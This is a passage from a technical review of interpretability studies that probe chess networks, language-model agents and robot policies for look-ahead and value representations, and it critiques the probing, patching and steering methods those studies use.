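Several later studies of chess networks looked for plans and moves. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* searches AlphaZero for concepts that human players don't yet have. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) looks for planning concepts in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, and *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) decodes future moves from Leela. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) reused Stockfish 8's concepts to change Leela's move choices. Their intervention targets the policy, so it doesn't show whether the value head uses the same concepts.

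A network that only evaluates positions would avoid the problem of shared layers. Stockfish has used one, called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), since version 12. According to *Chess AI* (2021), it has two small hidden layers and outputs a single number. Its inputs encode the pieces' positions relative to each king.

NNUE learned to predict what Stockfish's older, hand-written evaluation would be after a search of moderate depth, so it isn't a critic in the strict sense. Its output reflects a position a few moves ahead, not the end of the game. A natural label for a probe would be the material left after the exchanges in that search, with the current material as a baseline. Nobody seems to have published such a probe.

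*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tests the output of Leela and of Stockfish, which uses NNUE, by checking whether each engine gives the same evaluation to positions that should be worth the same, such as mirror images. Pairs like these could also help with probing. If neither player can castle, reflecting a position from left to right keeps its value the same but moves a coming capture to the other side of the board. A probe that reads the expected capture should therefore give opposite sides for the two positions, which a baseline that sees only the value could not do.

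## Leela Chess Zero: future moves inside the network

In chess, a move that the player will make two turns from now is an intermediate outcome, like the next key in Heist. It comes between the current board and the result of the game. For example, if a player can sacrifice a knight and then give mate with a rook, the win depends on a rook move that has not yet been played.

Three studies have looked for future moves inside Leela Chess Zero's network. All three examined layers that feed both the policy head and the value head. Two measured only the policy. The third also recorded the predicted game result, but not while editing the activations.

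### What the two heads read

Leela's network has 15 transformer layers and represents each of the 64 squares as a token with 768 activations. Two of the studies report about 109 million parameters, and the third reports about 95 million. Its developers trained it on games that an earlier network played using tree search. The policy head learned to predict how often the search visited each move, and the value head learned to predict the game's final result.

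The policy head scores a move using only the final activations of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. The value head uses the activations of all 64 squares. It reduces each square's to 32 numbers, combines them and outputs separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, whereas AlphaZero outputs a single value.

A third head predicts how many moves are left in the game. A probe could therefore recover that number from the shared layers even if the value head didn't use it.

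### Decoding the third move

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, began with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning first move. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

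The researchers wanted puzzles that require looking ahead, so they kept only those in which a much smaller network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10%. Leela also had to give each of those moves at least 50%, and the smaller network had to give the opponent's reply a fairly high probability. This left 22,500 puzzles. In 83% of them, the first two moves end on the same square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it.

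The selection makes the labels unusually suitable because the third move is both the correct move and the one Leela's policy would choose after the first two.

The probe receives the target square t of the first move, which is the square where the piece lands. It then gives every square y a score for being the target of the third move:

score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(t))

Here h(y) and h(t) are the activations at the two squares, and U and V are learned matrices that reduce each to 32 numbers. The probe was most accurate after layer 12, where it found the right square in 92% of held-out puzzles. The same probe reached 15% on a network with random weights. This baseline is important because the probe has about 49,000 weights and could learn part of the task itself.

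Jenner and colleagues did not report a value-only baseline, but it would be unlikely to work. The win, draw and loss probabilities can hardly identify one of 64 squares, since two equally certain wins may end in checkmate on different squares.

### Patching the square and cutting the connection

To test whether the policy uses the third move, the researchers made a corrupted copy of each board by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They looked for changes that spoiled the best move for Leela but barely changed the smaller network's output. They then patched one square at a time from the corrupted board into Leela's run on the original.

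They measured the effect in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct first move. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the targets of the first and third moves, lowered them by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

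In later layers, the target square of the first move mattered most. One attention head, L12H12, seems to carry much of the information there. An attention head copies information between tokens, using a weight for each pair. Zeroing the weight between the two target squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. This usually had a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. But in the 17% of puzzles where the first two moves end on different squares, zeroing the other weights had the larger effect, so this pathway may be specific to sacrifices.

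Other heads connect squares that a particular type of piece can move between. In the heads for the piece that would make the third move, the researchers blocked information leaving the move's target square. They preserved only the link to the square the piece came from. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The policy therefore seems to use the consequences of the third move as well as its location.

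None of these measurements involved the critic. Jenner and colleagues used the value head only to discard corrupted boards that looked much better for the player.

Repeating the patches and recording the win probability would test whether the critic also uses the third move. But if the corrupted board is worse for the player, a patch might lower the win probability just by carrying over the worse evaluation. A researcher could avoid this by using corrupted boards where the mate no longer works but another move wins, so that both boards have the same win probability. If the critic uses the mate, patching its square should lower the win probability on the original board, where nothing else wins.

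Patching h4 after layer 12 would be a more informative test than cutting the connection in L12H12. The policy needs the information at the first move's target square, but the value head could read the coming mate directly from h4. The policy hardly depends on h4 after layer 12, so a large drop in the win probability from patching it there would suggest that the two heads get the same future move from different squares.

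### Longer lines and competing moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves and grouped the puzzles by which moves end on the same square. In group 11234, for example, the first two moves end on the same square and each of the next three ends on a new one.

Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect in group 11223, where the opponent recaptures on the third move's square before the player moves elsewhere. The effect was moderate in 11234 and very weak in 11233, where the player's fifth move captures on the square the opponent has just moved to. Cruz found the same ranking of groups for the third move, which suggests that the network handles similar exchanges in a similar way whenever they occur. The seventh move's square had only a small effect, and probes predicted it only slightly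 better than probes on a random network did.

In group 12345, probes found the squares of the opponent's moves with high accuracy, but patching those squares had no significant direct effect on the policy in any group. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't establish that the policy uses the information directly. Cruz suggests the network may use these moves indirectly. They could also matter to the value head, since the strength of the opponent's best reply affects who wins.

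Cruz also tested whether the network considers more than one line. Only 609 of about four million puzzles were suitable, because the policy had to give each of two first moves at least a 30% probability, and each had to lead to a clear reply and a clear third move. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. The network therefore appears to represent more than the line it is about to choose.

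Cruz measured only the policy, but these puzzles would also suit an experiment on the critic. Each has one winning first move, so the two lines should differ in value even though the policy rates them about equally. Suppose the critic gives a 90% chance of winning after the right move and 20% after the other. If it averages the two, weighted by the policy, it should give the current position 55%. Patching the losing line's third move might shift the policy to 70% for the winning move, which would raise the average to 69%. A shift to 30% would lower it to 41%. An edit that only disturbed the network would be unlikely to raise the win probability in one case and lower it in the other.

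The accuracy of the probes for future moves fell sharply at the last layer in one group of seven-move puzzles. Cruz thinks this is because the policy and value heads rely more on the next move. That explanation fits how the policy head works but is untested for the value head. As in the Heist agent, earlier layers may already have used the information.

### When the network finds a solution and drops it

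Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves, so they could not measure how often the network computes a solution internally but outputs a different move. Sandmann and colleagues looked for such cases by applying the policy head to earlier layers, with the contributions of all later layers set to zero. They called a position a forgotten puzzle if the correct first move ranked highest in an earlier layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these, using filters similar to the earlier ones.

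In the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% of the solutions involve a sacrifice, and the policy replaces the solution with a quiet move in 68.3% of cases. The tests for look-ahead still gave positive results. Patching the third move's square had an unusually large effect, and probes found that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

A policy taken from an earlier layer is much weaker than the full one, so it may find some solutions by luck. Most of the correct moves are checks or captures, which the earlier layers tend to favor. To check whether luck explained the results, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which patching had indicated look-ahead and the correct move ranked first just before the last layer. Cutting the single connection in L12H12 made the move lose first place in 29.9% of them, while cutting all the head's other connections did so in 9.8%. Also cutting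 the corresponding connection in a second head raised the figure from 29.9% to 44.4%. Look-ahead therefore contributes to many of the forgotten solutions, and probably to more than these percentages reflect, since the information can take other routes.

Sandmann and colleagues argue that a learned preference for safe play overrides these solutions. They calculated how much each legal move changed a Stockfish score, such as the danger from the opponent's threats, and averaged the changes, weighted by the policy's move probabilities. Early and middle layers favored attacking moves, while later layers gave more weight to safety. Steering layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats made the network solve 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

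The steering also helped with puzzles that no layer had solved. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had solved before. It recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These percentages imply that about 235 of the 519 were puzzles no layer had solved. The steering may therefore work partly by making the policy more aggressive in general, which helps because so many puzzle solutions are sacrifices. The result is good evidence that caution in the late layers suppresses the right moves, but weaker evidence that steering simply lets the network play a solution it has already found.

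The two groups' findings are compatible. Jenner and colleagues show that look-ahead strongly influences the policy in many puzzles the network solves, but Sandmann and colleagues show that look-ahead can run in much the same way without determining the chosen move.

### What the critic predicts in forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues also recorded the value head's output. The table gives its average predictions for the player to move.

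| Puzzles | Win | Draw | Loss | Win, after the solution move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

In a forgotten puzzle, a probe can often find the third move of a winning line while the critic gives a low probability of winning. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers gave the probe the square where the correct first move lands. The probe therefore identifies how the line would continue if the player chose that move, which doesn't show that the network expects the player to choose it.

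For forgotten puzzles, the critic's direct estimate of the win probability, 21.6%, is close to the 23.0% implied by the policy's own choices. The researchers calculated the second figure by averaging the win probability after each legal move, weighted by the policy's probability of playing that move. The solution contributed 12.8 of the 23.0 percentage points, although the policy gave it a probability of only 16.9%.

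The agreement holds on average but can fail in single positions. In one puzzle, the policy gives a 28.7% probability to a queen sacrifice that forces mate, and the value head gives a 100% chance of winning after it. The policy-weighted average over moves must therefore be at least 28.7%, but the critic's direct estimate is 12.3%.

The low estimates are probably errors, even though they match the policy. A search chose the moves in the training games. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it visited the solution move more than any other move in 99.4% of them. A critic that accurately predicted the results of such games would give these positions nearly the same win probability before the solution move as after it.

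No one has recorded the critic's response while editing these positions. Patching the third move's square would be a good first test. If this removed the solution from consideration and the policy spread the solution's 16.9% probability proportionally over the other moves, the average win probability would fall from 23.0% to about 12%. A similar fall in the critic's output would suggest that its estimate already includes the winning line but gives it too little weight.

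A researcher could also apply the value head to earlier layers, as Sandmann and colleagues did with the policy head. If the win probability rose in the middle layers and fell in the last one, the late shift towards safety would be lowering the critic's estimate too. Recording the value during steering would test this more directly, but would need a control. Making the network less sensitive to threats could raise the win probability in any position, so the researcher would also need to steer in positions where the threats are real and the player has no winning reply. The estimate should stay low there and rise only in the forgotten puzzles.

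## Language-model agents: values that can be read but do not govern action

An agent that runs on a language model usually has no critic. The model receives a text description of the situation and writes its next action. Developers may have trained it with a stand-alone value model, but the agent doesn't need one when it acts. A probe for value therefore has to read the policy network. Since there is no value output for an edit to change, researchers have to test whether the agent uses the decoded value by checking whether its actions follow it.

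### Decoding the value of a move or a product

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied the language models Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. In their Grid environment, the agent crosses a 5 × 5 map to reach a goal. It sees only the four neighbouring squares, and the prompt lists everything it has seen so far. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent searches for products and buys one. It earns a reward between 0 and 1 depending on how well the purchase matches an instruction.

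The researchers probed for the value of each available action. In Grid, the value of a move is

V(s, a) = −d(s′, goal)

where s′ is the square the move leads to and d is the length of the shortest path from there. The path may cross squares the agent has not seen. In WebShop, they let the model continue 40 times after clicking on a product and averaged the rewards.

The WebShop value depends on the agent's own policy, as a critic's does, but the Grid value does not. Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal in only 12.6% of Grid episodes, and 81% of its episodes contained a loop. A critic trained on its play would often give a low value to a move towards the goal. The Grid probe therefore measures how good a move could be, which may differ greatly from what the agent achieves.

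All the probes were linear and read activations from before the model wrote anything. In Grid, the probe predicted the values of all four moves from the last token of the prompt. The baseline was the distance to the goal, ignoring obstacles. The probe still ranked the moves well where a known obstacle made this distance misleading, so it wasn't just picking up the goal's direction. In WebShop, the probe compared the activations at two products' identifiers and predicted which product had the higher value. Word overlap between product and instruction was already a strong baseline for this task.

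### Better options that the agent passes over

The table compares the probe's ranking with the agent's choice in the same situations.

| Environment and model | Probe right | Agent right | Probe right, agent wrong | Agent right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 97.9% | 41.4% | 58.3% | 1.8% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 99.7% | 62.3% | 37.5% | 0.1% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 98.2% | 64.2% | 34.2% | 0.2% |
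| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.3% | 48.7% | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 82.3% | 55.2% | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 80.2% | 49.9% | 39.8% | 9.5% |

In WebShop, the probe and the agent agreed in only 48% to 51% of cases, including those where both were wrong, so the decoded value predicts which of two products the agent will click no better than chance. However, Luo and colleagues kept only pages on which the agent clicked different products when they sampled its choice repeatedly. On pages where it always clicks the same product, its choices might follow the value more closely.

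Other studies have found similar gaps. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) fitted values for the states of a grid world to explain the agent's moves. Values obtained from activations before the model reasoned predicted 29.2% of new moves, compared with 45.2% for values obtained from activations afterwards. The same method recovered the optimal moves much better. In three failures, the agent correctly reported that a direction was blocked but moved that way anyway. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found that linear probes could recover both whether a model needed a tool and whether it would use one, although the two often differed.

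One objection is that the probe's direction may only partly match the representation that governs action. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) replies that an agent that leaves an accurate, easily accessible estimate unused still fails to convert its beliefs into good actions. Its main evidence compares the agent's payoff with the payoff from the best response to the decoded belief, which measures what the agent loses by not acting on that belief. But the researchers compute the best response outside the network, so the comparison can't show whether later layers can read the estimate.

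### Changing the decoded value

Luo and colleagues tried to make the agent prefer the option that the probe ranked higher. They first made small edits along the probe's direction, scaled to produce the desired change in the probe's output. These barely affected the agent's preferences. Larger edits along the same direction worked in some layers, but not consistently across tasks.

Their alternative, Natural Value Transport, learns how the activations normally change when the values change. From pairs of situations with value differences Δv and activation differences Δh, it finds the matrix B that minimises

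Σ wᵢ |Δhᵢ − B·Δvᵢ|² + λ|B|²

where wᵢ is the weight of each pair and λ penalises large entries in B. Suppose the value differs by 1 in one pair and by 2 in another, while the activations differ by (3, 0.1) and (6, 0.2). With equal weights and no penalty, B is (3, 0.1). A probe that reads only the second activation would also predict both value differences, but an edit along its direction may do almost nothing, as with Emneby and colleagues' least-squares probes. Adding (3, 0.1) also changes the first activation, which later layers may rely on.

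In late layers, the new method shifted the agent's preferences more consistently than the probe's direction did. Neither random directions of the same size nor a version with shuffled training data reproduced this pattern.

This is still weak evidence that the policy uses value. The two prompts in each Grid pair are nearly identical, but a neighbouring square is marked as an obstacle in one and as free in the other. The learned edit may therefore make the agent treat a square as blocked without changing any representation of value. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that switching prompts may change more inside the network than value. Pairs in which the obstacle is farther away would be a better test, because the same moves would be open in both prompts.

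The researchers also ran whole episodes in which they used the probe to choose the better option and the new method to push the agent towards it. On 100 Grid maps, this raised the success rate from 14% to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for Qwen2.5-32B. In WebShop, the average reward of Qwen2.5-32B rose from 0.358 to 0.452. In Grid, the researchers also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the map with the best valid move according to the probe, which may account for some of the improvement.

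Removing activations that carry value information can do far more damage on mathematics problems. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's answer would be correct. They then zeroed the 1% of activations with the largest probe weights, one layer at a time. Averaged over four layers, accuracy fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, compared with 74.6% after zeroing random activations. Zeroing the high-weight activations in one of the layers hardly changed scores on two tests of factual recall.

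The model depends on these activations, but it may not be using them to estimate its chance of success. Xu and colleagues note that these activations may overlap with unusually large ones. Zeroing the large ones could disrupt a long calculation for reasons unrelated to value.

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, report more direct evidence that a model uses such internal signals. Llama 3 70B solved simple reinforcement-learning problems from information in its prompt. The researchers found features that closely matched temporal-difference errors, the gaps between a value estimate and its updated target. Intervening on these features indicated that the model uses them to compute both the errors and action values.

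### Linear and two-layer probes for a map

The agents in Luo and colleagues' Grid had a correct list of the squares they had seen, so a faulty memory can't explain their mistakes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent's internal map might be wrong. They gave GPT-OSS-20B complete maps ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and probed three tokens just before the model began to reason.

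A linear probe identified the contents of 39.1% of squares correctly, while a two-layer probe identified about 70%. The two-layer probe often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, but the square it gave the highest goal probability was on average less than two steps from the real goal, even on the largest maps. The probe located walls less reliably.

Arghal and colleagues take the gap between the probes as a sign that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. But the gap may come from the design of the probe, which receives a square's coordinates along with the activations and has to name what is there. Consider a single row with only two labels, "goal" and "not goal", and suppose the activations encode the goal's position g linearly. A linear probe scores square x as

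a·g + b·x + c

Unless b is zero, this score is always highest at the same end of the row, wherever the goal is. A useful score would be −|x − g|, which a two-layer probe can compute because |x − g| = max(0, x − g) + max(0, g − x). The five labels in the real experiment loosen the restriction but don't remove it, so the linear probe could fail even if the model stored the goal's coordinates linearly.

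Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their linear map probe a separate output for each square. On the same model, it correctly labelled 96.3% of squares as free, blocked or unseen, compared with about 61% for always guessing the most common label at each position. Their maps were smaller and the prompt listed the known squares by coordinates, so this score isn't directly comparable with the earlier one. But the result shows that a linear probe can recover a map from this model under some conditions.

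The gap also disappears for distance to the goal, which a probe can predict without being given a square's coordinates. Before reasoning, R² was 0.42 for a linear probe and 0.40 for a nonlinear one. After reasoning, R² was 0.47 and 0.36, although the nonlinear probe had the smaller average error, 2.67 steps compared with 3.13.

Distance is the closest thing to a value in this study, because the best possible return depends on how many steps remain. Some of the score may come from map size, since long routes are possible only on large maps. A baseline given only map size would show how much of the score this explains.

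### Before and after reasoning

The two-layer probe's accuracy on the map fell from 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterwards, while a decoder for the agent's upcoming moves improved from 41.5% to 66.5% on the next move. For sequences of five or more moves, the decoder did better with the activations from before reasoning, from which it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases.

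Random guessing is too weak a baseline because agents often walk in a straight line. It would get all five moves right in about 0.1% of cases. If an agent repeated its previous move 60% of the time, a decoder that picked one direction at random and guessed it for all five moves would be right in about 3% of cases.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model from representing the map to choosing its next move. However, the agent can still attend to the grid in its prompt when it writes the action, even if the probed tokens no longer summarize the map well.

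On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real map. This suggests that some mistakes come from a faulty internal map, unlike those in Luo and colleagues' Grid. But about 87% of moves were optimal on the real map, so the agent's behaviour fits the real map better overall. The probe probably introduced some of the errors in the decoded map.

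Patching gave no evidence that the policy uses the decoded map at the probed tokens. Arghal and colleagues moved the agent or the goal and copied activations between the two versions of the grid. In 456 tests on single layers, the chosen action never changed. It did change when they patched all layers at once, either at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the action, but patching all layers at the grid's tokens is almost the same as giving the model the other map.

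### Predicting a robot's success

The same question arises for robots. A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers train it to imitate demonstrations, not to predict success. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) probed several such models on 1,400 successful and failed attempts at table-top tasks.

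The label at step t of a successful attempt of length T was 0.99^(T−1−t), so it rose towards 1 as the robot neared success. The label was always 0 in a failed attempt. The table gives the best R² of a linear probe for each source of features.

| Features | New attempts at known tasks | Unknown tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pi0.5, a robot policy | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| OpenVLA, a robot policy | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2, an image encoder | 0.69 | 0.51 |
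| CLIP, an image and text encoder | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Elapsed share of the attempt | 0.03 | 0.03 |

General-purpose encoders do almost as well as the policies. Most of the decoded information may therefore describe how far the visible scene is from success rather than what the policy expects.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of moments from the same task and time step whose labels differed by at least 0.2. Their main Pi0.5 probe ranked 94.2% of these pairs correctly, so its scores must reflect more than the task and the elapsed time. But the probe isn't a reliable measure of success at the instructed task. When the researchers kept the image and replaced the instruction, the probe scored the original instruction higher in only 53.7% of cases, and another probe of the same kind did so in 45.5%.

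### A selector outside the policy

Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to help choose Pi0.5's actions. At each decision point, they sampled 16 action sequences from the policy and tried the first five actions of each in a simulator. The probe scored the state each attempt reached. If any attempt completed the task, the selector chose the successful one with the highest probe score. Otherwise, it chose the attempt with the highest sum of simulator reward and probe score, after normalising both.

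| Task | Policy's usual choice | Random choice among samples | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a plate | 26.67% | 33.67% | 44.33% |
| Put a bottle on a wine rack | 35.67% | 36.00% | 44.00% |
| Open a middle drawer | 38.67% | 37.33% | 39.33% |

The improvement over random choice was statistically significant for the plate (p = 0.003) and the wine rack (p = 0.026), but the drawer showed no clear improvement. The gains can't be attributed to the probe alone, because the selector also had data on which attempts had succeeded and how much reward each had earned. Running the selector without the probe would show how much the probe adds. The method is also slow, taking about 482 seconds per plate episode compared with 22 for the policy alone.

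Even if the probe caused the whole improvement, the policy might not use the information the probe reads, because the selector only picks from the policy's samples and does not change its computation. A selector could probably use a DINOv2 probe, whose scores are nearly as good, in the same way even if the policy had no access to DINOv2's features.

The selector also gives the probe an image of the state after the actions, which the policy doesn't have when it acts. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) distinguishes probing for a quantity in the current state from predicting its future value given the current representation and a planned series of actions. Zhang and colleagues' probe does the former, and the simulator supplies the future state. The policy would have to predict the effects of its actions before it could use the same score to choose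 among them.
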